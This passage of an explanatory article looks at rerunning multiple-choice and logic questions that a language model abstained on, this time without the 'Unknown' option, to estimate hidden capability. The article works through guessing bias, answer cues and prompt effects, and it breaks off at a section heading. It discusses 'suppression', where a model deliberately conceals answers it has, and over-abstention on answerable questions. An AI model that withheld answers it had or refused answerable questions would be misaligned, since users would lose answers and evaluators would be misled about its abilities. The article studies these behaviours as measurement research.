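# Rerunning abstained questions without the "Unknown" option: what above-chance accuracy shows about hidden capability

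## Abstaining, forced choice and the level of chance

Large language models sometimes decline to answer a question. In a test with fixed answer choices, they can do so by picking a choice such as "Unknown", if the test offers one. Suppose a model picks "Unknown" on 100 true/false questions, each of which has a correct answer. The tester then removes the "Unknown" option and asks the model the same 100 questions again. This time the model gets 66 right, compared with the roughly 50 expected from flipping a coin.

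Luck is a poor explanation for the extra 16 correct answers. The number of heads in 100 coin flips has a standard deviation of 5, so 66 is more than three standard deviations above the expected 50, and a coin would do that well only about once in 1,100 tries. The model may have had some of the answers all along and withheld them by choosing "Unknown". It may instead have had a slight lean toward the right answer on most of the questions, too weak to count as knowledge but enough to produce the same 66 overall. Or the second round of questioning may have drawn more effort from the model than the first. These explanations differ greatly on what the model could do when it abstained, and the score alone can't distinguish between them.

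*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention broadly as the refusal to answer a query, and includes a range of behaviour, even replies that decline and then venture an answer. On questions with fixed choices, an *abstain option* is a choice such as "Unknown" or "I don't know" that lets the respondent decline to answer, and *abstention* means choosing it. An *answerable question* is one whose correct answer is among the other, substantive options, so a grader marks abstaining on it as wrong. In a *forced choice* format, the respondent must pick one of the substantive options.

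The *chance level* is the accuracy of uniform random guessing. With k options it is 1/k, which is 50% for true/false questions and 25% for questions with four choices. A model that knows nothing may not guess uniformly, so 1/k is only a reference point. *Rerun accuracy* is the share of previously abstained questions that the model answers correctly once the abstain option is removed, and the *gap from chance* is rerun accuracy minus the chance level. In the example, rerun accuracy is 66% and the gap from chance is 16 percentage points.

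### Four reasons for choosing "Unknown"

A model may answer "Unknown" because the question has no determinable answer. For example, "Anna is taller than Ben" does not establish whether Ben is taller than Carl. Abstaining is then correct, and a tester who forced a choice between "True" and "False" would have no correct answer to grade that choice against.

The model may abstain on a question that has an answer because it lacks the knowledge. If it is then forced to choose, it can only guess, so its accuracy over many such questions should be close to chance.

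The model may also have *partial knowledge*, meaning evidence that favours one option without making it sure. A model that gives "True" a probability of 66% could sensibly choose "Unknown" when the test offers it. Under forced choice it will pick "True", and if its probabilities are accurate, it will be right about two times in three. On a hundred such questions it would get about 66 right, as in the example, without knowing any of the answers.

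Another possibility is *suppression*, where the model has the answer when it abstains but does not give it. The term covers both deliberate concealment and a habit picked up in training. Under forced choice, such a model should get nearly everything right.

The model probably abstained for different reasons on different questions, but the rerun gives a single accuracy figure for all 100.

Wen and colleagues classify abstention differently, by when a system *ought* to abstain. They consider whether the query can be answered, whether the model is confident enough in its knowledge, and whether human values permit an answer. The last criterion covers cases such as dangerous requests, which rarely arise in true/false logic puzzles. They treat confidence as a value from 0 to 1, so their scheme easily accommodates partial knowledge. Suppression has no separate category, since no designer would ask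 for it, but it would fall under over-abstention, their term for abstaining unnecessarily. They report studies in which fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) made models more conservative and led them to wrongly refuse more queries.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. This is evidence that a model's output can differ from what it has worked out internally. It makes the reverse case, suppression, more plausible, but it does not show that models withhold correct answers.

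### Why developers want abstention

Developers want models to abstain because the alternative is often a confident falsehood, usually called a hallucination. Part of the blame falls on tests that give "I don't know" no credit and so reward guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. An article of the same title on the company's website, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, holds that errors are worse than abstentions, and compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

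| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The older model answered almost everything, and its accuracy was two percentage points higher than the newer model's, but its error rate was forty-nine points higher. Of the questions that each model did answer, the newer one got 46% right and the older one 24%. These figures are only weak evidence that the newer model could have correctly answered few of the questions it declined, because they compare two different models and nobody forced the newer one to answer those questions. SimpleQA also has no options to pick from, so blind guessing would score close to zero.

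How readily a model should abstain remains a trade-off. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that its 2026 model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions, which the model must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower.

### How researchers score it

To score abstention, a tester needs to know for each question whether the model should have answered. Wen and colleagues set out the possible outcomes in a grid, with N₁ to N₅ standing for the number of questions in each cell:

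| | Model answers correctly | Model answers incorrectly | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model should answer | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Model should abstain | – | N₄ | N₅ |

Most of the usual measures are ratios of these cells. Abstention *precision*, N₅/(N₃ + N₅), is the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Abstention *recall*, usually N₅/(N₄ + N₅), is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. The survey's formula for recall also includes N₂ in the denominator, on the reasoning that a model about to answer wrongly should have abstained too. The over-conservativeness score, N₃/(N₁ + N₂ + N₃), measures excessive caution.

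*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses recall as its main measure. The group, at Meta, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others ask for a subjective judgement or for facts that may have changed since the model's training. Many leave out essential background or don't specify what the user wants. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the group took existing problems and made two copies of each, one intact and one with everything before the final question removed.

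Because the models reply in free text, a second language model has to judge whether each reply is an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. A test with an explicit abstain option avoids this source of error, because the selected option shows whether the model abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. They also report that reasoning fine-tuning, the training that turns an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model, lowered abstention performance by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Average recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for a DeepSeek R1 version of it, and from 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1. These drops of 20 and 28 percentage points average 24, so the reported 24% appears to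 mean percentage points of recall. Relative to the starting values, recall fell by roughly 30% and 39%.

Accuracy on questions with known answers rose slightly in both pairs, so the fine-tuning had not simply damaged the models. The models also often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite final answer. However, two pairs are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning training in general, and these models date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached a recall of 0.66, about the same as the ordinary chat models in the test. Tülu 3, a family of models with a published checkpoint after each stage of training, gives weaker support. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered recall from 0.53 to 0.51 in the small version and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the large one.

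All of this concerns models that answer when they should have abstained, the N₄ cell. AbstentionBench also contains answerable questions and measures precision to catch over-abstention. It found precision close to 1 on most datasets and concentrated on recall. But most of those datasets pose open-ended questions without an "Unknown" option, so high precision on them is weak evidence about a format that offers one.

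The rerun audit covers N₃, abstentions on answerable questions. The over-conservativeness score counts these abstentions but doesn't show what the model would have answered, so the audit reruns the questions without the "Unknown" option. Its main example is an experiment by Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They see no conflict with AbstentionBench, because they think training can leave a model abstaining too little on unanswerable questions and too much on answerable ones.

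### Logic questions with three labels

The experiment by Ling and colleagues relies on a type of logic question in which "Unknown" is sometimes the correct answer. Each question gives a set of facts and a conclusion. The label is True if the conclusion follows from the facts, False if its negation follows, and Unknown if neither does. Take these facts:

- Every ferry in the harbour carries a radio.
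- No ferry with a radio has a green hull.
- The Marigold is a ferry in the harbour.

"The Marigold carries a radio" is True. "The Marigold has a green hull" is False, which takes two steps to derive: the ferry carries a radio, and ferries with radios do not have green hulls. "The Marigold has a white hull" is Unknown, because the facts rule out only green. The audit would use only answerable conclusions, like the first two.

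The prompt contains everything the model needs, so "knowing" the answer means being able to derive it from the prompt rather than remembering facts about ferries. "Unknown" can also mean either "I could not work this out" or "the facts leave this open", and the grader sees the same word in both cases. The second is a claim about the facts and can be wrong. For example, a model that overlooks the fact about green hulls may pick "Unknown" because it mistakenly concludes that the facts leave the Marigold's colour open.

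Applied to questions of this type, the audit has five steps:

1. Take questions whose correct label is True or False, and ask them with "Unknown" as a third option.
2. Collect the questions on which the model chose "Unknown".
3. Ask those questions again with only "True" and "False" on offer.
4. Work out the rerun accuracy.
5. Compare it with the chance level of 50%.

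## Converting rerun accuracy into a share of known answers

Rerun accuracy lumps together answers that the model knew and answers that it guessed. Ling and colleagues separate them by assuming that, on each abstained question, the model either knows the answer and gives it once "Unknown" is gone, or knows nothing and picks "True" or "False" at random. Write P for rerun accuracy and α for the *known share*, the fraction of abstained questions to which the model knows the answer. The model gets every known question right and half of the others:

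P = α + (1 − α)/2

Solving for α gives

α = 2P − 1

For the model that got 66 of 100 questions right, α is 32%. On this account, 32 of its right answers were known and the other 34 came from guessing on the remaining 68 questions. The known share is twice the 16-point gap from chance, because guessing would have got half of the 32 known answers right anyway.

Ling and colleagues gave three models 500 answerable questions from each of two logic datasets. FLD consists of synthetic puzzles in formal logic, and FOLIO of human-annotated puzzles in ordinary language. Rerun accuracy varied widely across the six combinations of model and dataset:

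| | Rerun accuracy (P) | Known share (2P − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the six (GPT-5.4-nano on FLD) | 52.5% | 5% |
| All six pooled | 66.1% | 32% |
| Highest of the six | 83.4% | 67% |

The pooled figure depends heavily on GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD. Based on the published abstention rates, the three models abstained about 1,040 times, and this combination accounts for a third of those abstentions. Without it, pooled rerun accuracy rises to about 73%, which converts to a known share of about 46%. The conversion also doubles the sampling error, so even the pooled 32% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

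### More than two options

With k options the chance level is 1/k, and the same reasoning gives

P = α + (1 − α)/k, so α = (kP − 1)/(k − 1)

Suppose a model abstained on 200 four-option questions and gets 80 of them right in the rerun. P is 40%, so α is (1.6 − 1)/3, or 20%. This matches the score, since 40 known answers plus a quarter of the 160 guesses makes 80. Accuracy here is 15 percentage points above chance. On true/false questions, the same gap would mean a known share of 30%, so gaps from tests with different numbers of options are comparable only after they are converted to known shares.

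Educational testers have used this calculation for decades under the name "correction for guessing". Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and C the number of options per question. In his example, a student taking a 50-question, five-option test gets 25 right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. If the 12 wrong answers were all blind guesses, we would expect about 3 of the right answers to be lucky guesses, so the corrected score is 22. When the student leaves nothing blank, dividing the corrected score by the number of questions gives the k-option formula for α.

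Frary thought "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, because the corrected scores are not reasonable estimates of what students would have scored without guessing. A student who can rule out one of four options on each of 15 questions, and then guesses among the remaining three, will get about 5 right. The formula gives a score of 1⅔ known answers, though the student knew none, because it is based on guesses succeeding a quarter of the time and these succeeded a third of the time.

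### Why 32% might be a lower bound

Ling and colleagues call their 32% a "strict lower bound" on the share of abstentions where the model had the answer, but they don't say why. The best justification is that the formula doesn't account for questions the model may be confidently wrong about. In a long deduction, for example, a model that overlooks one "not" can confidently reach the opposite of the right answer.

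Let β be the share of abstained questions on which the model has a wrong answer and gives it. Let g be the *guess rate*, meaning its accuracy on questions where it has no answer at all. Then

P = α + (1 − α − β)g

If guesses are right half the time, g is 1/2. Doubling both sides gives 2P = 1 + α − β, and therefore

α = 2P − 1 + β

Since β can't be negative, the true known share is at least 2P − 1. If the model was confidently wrong on 10% of the abstained questions, the pooled known share would be 42% instead of 32%. Confident errors can't outnumber the wrong answers, which made up 33.9% of the reruns, so α can't exceed 66.1%. Assuming fair guessing, the pooled result is compatible with any known share from 32% to 66%.

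The claim that α is at least 2P − 1 depends on several assumptions:

- Every abstained question has a correct answer, and the dataset's label matches it.
- The model knows the answer, is confidently wrong or has nothing to go on. Partial knowledge, which a later section covers, doesn't fit any of these.
- Where the model has nothing to go on, it is right at most half the time.
- The model already had the known answers when it abstained. If the rerun prompt made it work harder and it solved some questions only then, α measures what it can do in the rerun.
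- There are enough questions for luck to average out. The bound applies to expected accuracy, and a lucky run can push the estimate above the true value.

The model doesn't have to answer every known question correctly. Occasional slips lower P, which makes the estimate more cautious.

To generalize the assumption about guessing, let h be the model's accuracy on all the questions it doesn't know the answer to, including those where it is confidently wrong. Then α = (P − h)/(1 − h), which falls as h rises and equals 2P − 1 when h is exactly one half. So 2P − 1 is a lower bound if h is at most one half and an overestimate if h is higher. Confident errors lower h. The rest of this section mostly covers factors that raise it.

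### Guessing better than chance

A model with no idea of the answer may still favour one label. Suppose that 60% of the abstained questions have the label False, and that an ignorant model says "False" 80% of the time. It is right on 80% of the False questions and 20% of the True ones:

g = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

If there are no confident errors, the known share is (P − g)/(1 − g). At the pooled rerun accuracy of 66.1%, this is 0.101/0.44, or about 23%, so the "lower bound" of 32% was nine points too high.

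The damage depends on how high rerun accuracy was to begin with:

| Rerun accuracy | Known share if g = 50% | if g = 56% | if g = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 5% | below zero | below zero |
| 66.1% | 32% | 23% | 15% |
| 83.4% | 67% | 62% | 59% |

A negative value means that the model did worse than its own guessing would predict, so the result gives no sign of known answers. Allowing for a preference for one label barely weakens the 83.4% result, and no plausible preference would fully explain it. Even a very slight preference could fully explain the 52.5% result.

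Both parts of the example are necessary. If f is the fraction of guessed questions labelled False and q is the probability that the model says "False" when guessing, then

g = 1/2 + 2(f − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If either the labels or the model's guesses are evenly split between True and False, g is 1/2. If they lean in opposite directions, g drops below 1/2 and the bound becomes safer. If they lean the same way, g rises above 1/2. In the extreme case, a model that always says "False" would score 66.1% without knowing anything if 66.1% of the questions were False.

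Ling and colleagues took 250 True and 250 False questions from each dataset, but the questions on which a model abstained may not be evenly split. A model might find it easier to prove a conclusion than to refute one, and so abstain more often on False questions. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 347 of the 500 FLD questions, so at most 250 of those, or 72%, could be False. The other five combinations of model and dataset had fewer than 250 abstentions each, so all of the abstentions in any of them could be on False questions. Ling and colleagues report rerun accuracy by model and dataset but not by label, and they don't give the label split of the abstentions. They have published their code and datasets, so this should be easy to check.

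There is a reason to suspect a lean towards "False" on logic puzzles in particular. A model that can't find a proof of the conclusion has grounds for choosing "Unknown". Take that option away, and "False" is the closest substitute for "not proven". One of the examples that Ling and colleagues reproduce from FOLIO may show this. The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". The conclusion is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing in the premises made Jack an iPhone, and abstained. In the rerun it answered "False", which matches the label. But "False" only follows if "either... or" rules out being both, and the reasoning behind the abstention never used that. A model that says "False" whenever it fails to find a proof would have scored the same point. (If "either... or" allows both, the correct label is Unknown and the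 question shouldn't be in the audit.)

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) provides direct evidence that models favour particular answers. It tested 12 open-weight models on sets of yes/no questions in which each answer was correct equally often, and found a moderate bias towards "No" across all of them. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B showed a severe bias on a set of simple reading-comprehension questions. It was 59% accurate, and its bias score implies that it gave the same answer about 91% of the time. Correcting for that preference raised its accuracy to 88%. Larger models and instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) were usually less biased.

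Newer models still have this problem. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 questions, such as whether "Savir is probably going to be at the party" implies that he might be there. Most models consistently preferred "Yes" or "No" regardless of the logic, and which answer they preferred varied by model. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answering in English leaned towards "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite.

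None of these experiments used Ling and colleagues' prompts, and a preference for "No" may not carry over to "False", but the results make q = 80% a reasonable concern. We still lack f, the label split among the abstentions.

In multiple-choice questions, a preference for a position or letter can have the same effect. If a guessing model favours option C, and C is correct more often than the other options among the abstained questions, g rises above 1/k. Bhatt and Ivanova found a strong preference for option 1 on questions with three numbered choices, and one model never chose option 2. On four-option questions, the models spread their answers more evenly.

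### Answering without the question

A guess can also do better than chance because the wording contains clues to the answer. Researchers have studied this for years in *natural language inference*, a task closely related to the logic puzzles. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To test for such clues, researchers train a classifier on the hypothesis alone, which in principle should do no better than guessing.

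On SNLI, a well-known natural language inference dataset, a small model trained on hypotheses alone reached 69.4% accuracy, according to *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023). Random guessing among the three labels would get 33.3%, and with the premises included the model reached 88.3%. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces the hypothesis-only accuracy to how crowd workers were asked to write the hypotheses, which produced recognisable patterns. Negation is the clearest pattern. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the words that most strongly signal a contradiction.

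Machine-written questions can have the same weakness. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports hypothesis-only success on datasets that language models wrote. FLD is also synthetic, so crowd workers' habits can't have affected it, but the procedure that generates its puzzles could leave patterns of its own. Finding out would require a hypothesis-only test. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran that test on ten datasets and argued that every new dataset should come with such a baseline. Ling and colleagues compare their reruns with 50% and don't report a hypothesis-only baseline.

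The multiple-choice version of this test shows a model the options without the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models this way on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 cases, the models significantly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points. Memorised test questions didn't seem to be the reason, because accuracy was about the same as the baseline when the researchers kept the question but made the options identical or blank, so that only memory could help.

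Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further and trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing any questions. It learned to do this remarkably well. The table below takes some of these results and runs them through the known-share formula, as though they were rerun accuracies:

| Test | Options | Accuracy without the premise or question | Known share by the formula |
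|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, trained on hypotheses only | 3 | 69% | 54% |
| TruthfulQA v2, trained on options only | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU, trained on options only | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro, trained on options only | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| HellaSwag, LLaMA-2 shown options only | 4 | 58.5% | 45% |

For a classifier that never saw a question, the formula gives a 66% share of known answers on TruthfulQA v2, about the same as the highest share in Ling and colleagues' experiment.

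The comparison is unfair to ordinary models in one way, because Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier specifically to exploit these patterns. When they prompted the same small model without that training, it got only 23% on MMLU-Pro, still more than double the chance level of 10%. They also note that a model that can use such patterns may not do so when it can read the question.

This sort of success may not be guessing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the options-only test with 12 newer models and read the reasoning that some of them wrote out. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was as shallow as expected, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled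 out options that were false in themselves, or worked out what the question must have been. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly.

A model that eliminates "spiders eat grass" because it knows what spiders eat is using knowledge, even if it isn't shown the question. So on multiple-choice tests, options-only accuracy partly reflects luck and surface patterns, and partly knowledge that the tester might reasonably want to count. This objection is weaker for true/false logic puzzles, because the answer is supposed to follow from the stated facts, and a model that answers correctly without seeing them hasn't deduced it.

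For Ling and colleagues' main result, the options are always "True" and "False", so the relevant cues are those in the conclusions. They also gave the models four-option questions, but the models abstained on at most 7.4% of these in any combination of model and dataset, which left few abstentions to rerun.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

A model that picks the right option without luck or giveaways may still be unable to produce the answer unaided. Frary gives the example of a spelling test, where students score higher when they choose from a list than when they write the words, partly because they can recognise a correct spelling that they couldn't have produced.

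In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured this difference in 25 language models across 15 benchmarks. They asked questions with the options shown and again as free text. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher when they could see the options before reasoning.

Some of that gain comes from guessing, and Raman and colleagues' correction for it also tests the known-share formula. If a model can produce the answer to a share A of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it should score 0.75A + 0.25 on the multiple-choice version. This is the k-option formula with the known share measured directly. Reasoning models tended to score higher than it predicts. For example, a hypothetical model that can produce half the answers should score 62.5%. If it scores 75% instead, the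 formula gives a known share of 67%, though the model can produce only 50% of the answers.

Working out an answer and then choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Raman and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of seeing the options to elimination and to patterns in the options. When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance.

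Chandak and colleagues found a similar gap on individual questions. They gave hard mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-7B, an older and fairly small model, and used an automatic checker to establish which ones it could solve in free text. They then measured agreement with that checker on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple-choice results scored only 0.26, and 85% of the disagreements were problems the model got right with options and wrong without. Grades from a second language model, which compared the free-text answers with a reference solution, scored at least 0.97.

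A true/false puzzle is harder to turn into a free-text question because the prompt already contains the conclusion. The closest equivalent is to ask for a proof and check the steps. A known share calculated from "True" and "False" answers therefore applies only to reaching the right verdict. The share of verdicts the model could prove is probably lower.

### Better ways to estimate the known share

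The simplest improvement is to report rerun accuracy separately for True and False questions. In the worked case above, where the model knows 23% of the answers and otherwise says "False" 80% of the time, it gets 85% of the False questions right and 38% of the True ones. A gap that large would lead readers to question whether 50% is the right guess rate.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on True and False questions, here 61.5%. Using it as P in the original formula gives 23%, the correct value. This works for any strength of preference because a model that guesses "False" with probability q gets a share q of the False questions right and 1 − q of the True ones, which always average to one half. With confident errors included, the result is α − β, which is again a lower bound, provided the share of known answers is about the same under both labels. Balanced accuracy would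 fix the main weakness in the 32% figure, and it needs no new model runs if the original answers were saved.

Hasan and colleagues prefer a harsher measure, the competence floor, which is the lower of the two accuracies. They argue that an average can look good even when a model is nearly perfect on one label and very poor on the other. Only 9 of their 29 models had a floor above chance. In the worked case the floor is 38%, so the model fails even though it knows nearly a quarter of the answers. The floor is therefore a good test of whether to rely on a model, but a poor estimate of how much it knows.

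Another measure comes from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one of the answers. Let H be the share of True questions on which the model says "True" and F the share of False questions on which it says "True". The ability to tell them apart, or *sensitivity*, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that can't distinguish True from False has a d′ of zero, whichever label it prefers. The preference appears in a second number, the *criterion*, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. In the worked case H is 0.38 and F is 0.15, which gives a d′ of about 0.72 and a criterion of about 0.66, a clear lean towards "False".

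*Represented but misread* (2026) gives some evidence that this separation works for language models. When models judged whether texts were AI-written, changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16. In a related test, where the prompt stated how common AI texts were, the models gave the same answer to nearly every text in 24 of 72 comparisons, and the criterion didn't move at all. Such one-sided answers make d′ hard to estimate. Converting d′ into a known share also requires further assumptions, because signal detection theory treats evidence as a matter of degree, while the known-share formula treats it as all-or-nothing.

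For multiple-choice questions, the tester should shuffle the options. If the correct answer is equally likely to appear in each position, choosing by position gives an accuracy of exactly 1/k. Shuffling doesn't remove cues in the wording. It also doesn't correct for a preference for "True" or "False" in true/false questions, because reordering the words doesn't change which one is correct. The tester could instead ask each question a second time with the conclusion negated. Each pair then has one "True" and one "False" answer, and a model that knows the answer should switch between them. But negation can change how hard a question is. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy differences of up to 64 percentage points between negated and non-negated versions of questions with the same meaning.

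Finally, the tester can measure the guess rate, g. For a logic puzzle, the tester deletes the facts, keeps the conclusion, and makes the model choose between "True" and "False" on the same questions on which it had abstained. The model's accuracy estimates g in α = (P − g)/(1 − g). The measurement has to use the same model, dataset and prompt as the rerun. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied their bias corrections in settings other than the ones they had been calculated for, only about 10% of the transfers to another model or another prompt succeeded, and 22% of those to another dataset.

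Even a measured guess rate is imperfect. A model that isn't shown the facts may answer "False" more often than one that has them but can't use them, so this baseline should also be split by label. On multiple-choice questions, the baseline is measured by showing the model only the options. That baseline will include some of the real knowledge that Balepur and colleagues described, so subtracting it makes the estimated share of known answers too low. For these questions, it would be sensible to report the estimate twice, once with the measured guess rate and once with 1/k.

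## What the rerun prompt changes besides the missing option

A *plain rerun* isolates the effect of the "Unknown" option by asking the same question in a fresh conversation, with only that option removed from the wording. Ling and colleagues instead used a *follow-up rerun*. They continued the conversation in which the model had abstained, with its earlier "Unknown" still in view. In a further message, they asked the model to take more care, stated that the question could be reasoned out, and demanded "True" or "False".

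The model therefore gets a second attempt at the puzzle, a hint that the puzzle has an answer, and some pressure to change its own answer. The pressure is probably the least harmful of these, because the message favours neither label. A model that changes its answer with no information about which label is right can only guess, and the known-share formula already accounts for guesses. The second attempt is a bigger problem, because the formula also counts as known any puzzles that the model solves only during the rerun.

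### What the model learns when "Unknown" disappears

The hint is the hardest part to get rid of, because even a plain rerun contains a version of it. Suppose a model reads a puzzle and gives "True" a probability of 0.30, "False" 0.10 and "Unknown" 0.60. "Unknown" is the most probable label, so the model should choose it. The tester then removes that option. If the model takes the shorter list to mean that the correct label is either True or False, Bayes' rule gives

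P(True | True or False) = 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

The model now assigns 75% confidence to "True" without any further reasoning about the facts. It still rates "True" three times as likely as "False". The only new information, which came from the tester, is that the facts settle the question.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, it will be right on 75% of the answerable questions of this kind. The formula converts that to a known share of 50%, though the model didn't know any of the answers. When it abstained, it gave "True" only a 30% chance of being correct.

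The hint that there is an answer could also lead the model to keep looking for a proof when it would otherwise have stopped and concluded that the facts leave the question open.

Removing "Unknown" gives the model more information when "Unknown" was a more plausible correct label. In FLD and FOLIO, it is one of three labels that can be correct, so removing it is informative. On an ordinary multiple-choice test, nearly every question has a correct option and "I don't know" mostly expresses ignorance, so removing it reveals very little.

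### The instruction changes too

Ling and colleagues also asked their questions without an "Unknown" option from the start. On the logic questions, the versions with and without that option differ in both the list of options and the instruction. The model is asked whether the conclusion is "true, false, or undetermined" in the first version and "true or false" in the second. On the multiple-choice questions, only the list of options changes.

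This might help explain why the models abstained so much more on logic questions. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69% of the FLD questions, while no model abstained on more than 7.4% of the four-option questions in any combination. When the instruction includes "undetermined" as part of the task, the model has to consider it every time, but it can more easily ignore an extra option at the end of a list.

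However, the two formats differ in other ways that could matter as much. "Unknown" is a genuine label in the logic datasets, and a long deduction gives a model more chances to get stuck than a question where it can recognise the right option. Ling and colleagues also tried a random word as the extra option, but the instruction for the logic questions still included "undetermined", so that test doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. A tester could isolate it by offering "Unknown" under the "true or false" instruction, and by adding "or undetermined" to the instruction for multiple-choice questions. If abstention fell in the first case and rose in the second, the wording would account for part of the difference.

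### Jack and the iPhone

The FOLIO puzzle about Jack shows how a model can use the tester's hint to reach the right label. GPT-5.4-nano abstained because nothing in the premises implied that Jack was an iPhone, then gave the correct label, "False", in the rerun. Ling and colleagues attribute the abstention to the extra option and think the model can reach the answer once that option is removed.

A full refutation would go as follows:

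1. Jack is human.
2. Jack is either a human or a phone, and not both.
3. So Jack is not a phone.
4. An iPhone is a phone, so Jack is not an iPhone.
5. So it is false that Jack is a thing and an iPhone.

The reasoning behind the abstention shows only that the model found no proof, which is compatible with both "False" and "Unknown".

In the rerun prompt, the tester adds the premise that the conclusion must be either True or False. The model can then validly infer that the conclusion is False if the original premises don't prove it True. It could not have made this inference when "Unknown" was still a possible label. It may have worked out the proper refutation in the rerun, but the answer "False" doesn't show that it did.

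A model that fails to find a proof can't be certain that none exists, but "False" may still be a good guess. Suppose a model gets 250 True and 250 False questions. It proves 175 of the True conclusions, refutes 100 of the False ones, and abstains on the rest, leaving 75 True and 150 False questions for the rerun. If it answers "False" to all of them, it scores 67%, almost exactly the experiment's pooled result. The formula then gives a known share of 33%, even though the model refuted none of the 150 False conclusions.

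Splitting the results by label would expose this immediately, because the model would get every False question right and every True question wrong.

### Estimating the result of a plain rerun

Ling and colleagues don't report a plain rerun of the abstained questions, but their results on the full set allow a rough estimate. When a model abstains on an answerable question, it loses the point it might have won by answering. If adding "Unknown" has no effect on its accuracy on the other questions, the whole drop in accuracy comes from the abstained ones. Let A₂ be accuracy with two options, A₃ accuracy with "Unknown" added, and a the abstention rate. Then

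plain-rerun accuracy = (A₂ − A₃)/a

For example, if accuracy fell from 70% to 50% and the model abstained on 35% of the questions, it would have got 57% of the abstained questions (20 out of 35) right with only two options.

The published accuracies and abstention rates also give an estimated accuracy for a plain rerun of about 57% overall, and between 55% and 60% for individual model and dataset combinations. The overall estimate corresponds to a known share of roughly 15%, less than half the reported 32%. The two methods differ most where the follow-up rerun scored highest. In the combination that scored 83.4%, the estimate for a plain rerun is at least 23 points lower. For GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which scored 52.5% in the follow-up rerun, the estimate is slightly higher.

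The 57% estimate depends on the assumption about the other questions. A plain rerun could have reached 66.1% if accuracy on those questions was about 4.6 points higher with "Unknown" on offer than without it. That difference is about 90 of nearly 2,000 questions. It is plausible because a model that can abstain tends to answer the questions on which that particular attempt went well, and some of that luck disappears in a new attempt. So 57% may be too low, although it would be too high if removing "Unknown" made the model better at the other questions.

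Ling and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote when they could answer only "True" or "False". Of the traces that reached a definite label, 58.2% favoured the correct one, which would convert to a known share of 16%. The 58.2% figure excludes traces that reached no definite label, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy, but it is much closer to 57% than to 66%.

The models have already answered the abstained questions in the two-option version, in separate conversations and without the follow-up message, so there is no need to rely on estimates. Looking up those answers would give the result of a plain rerun, apart from the change of instruction.

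### Abstentions that disappear by themselves

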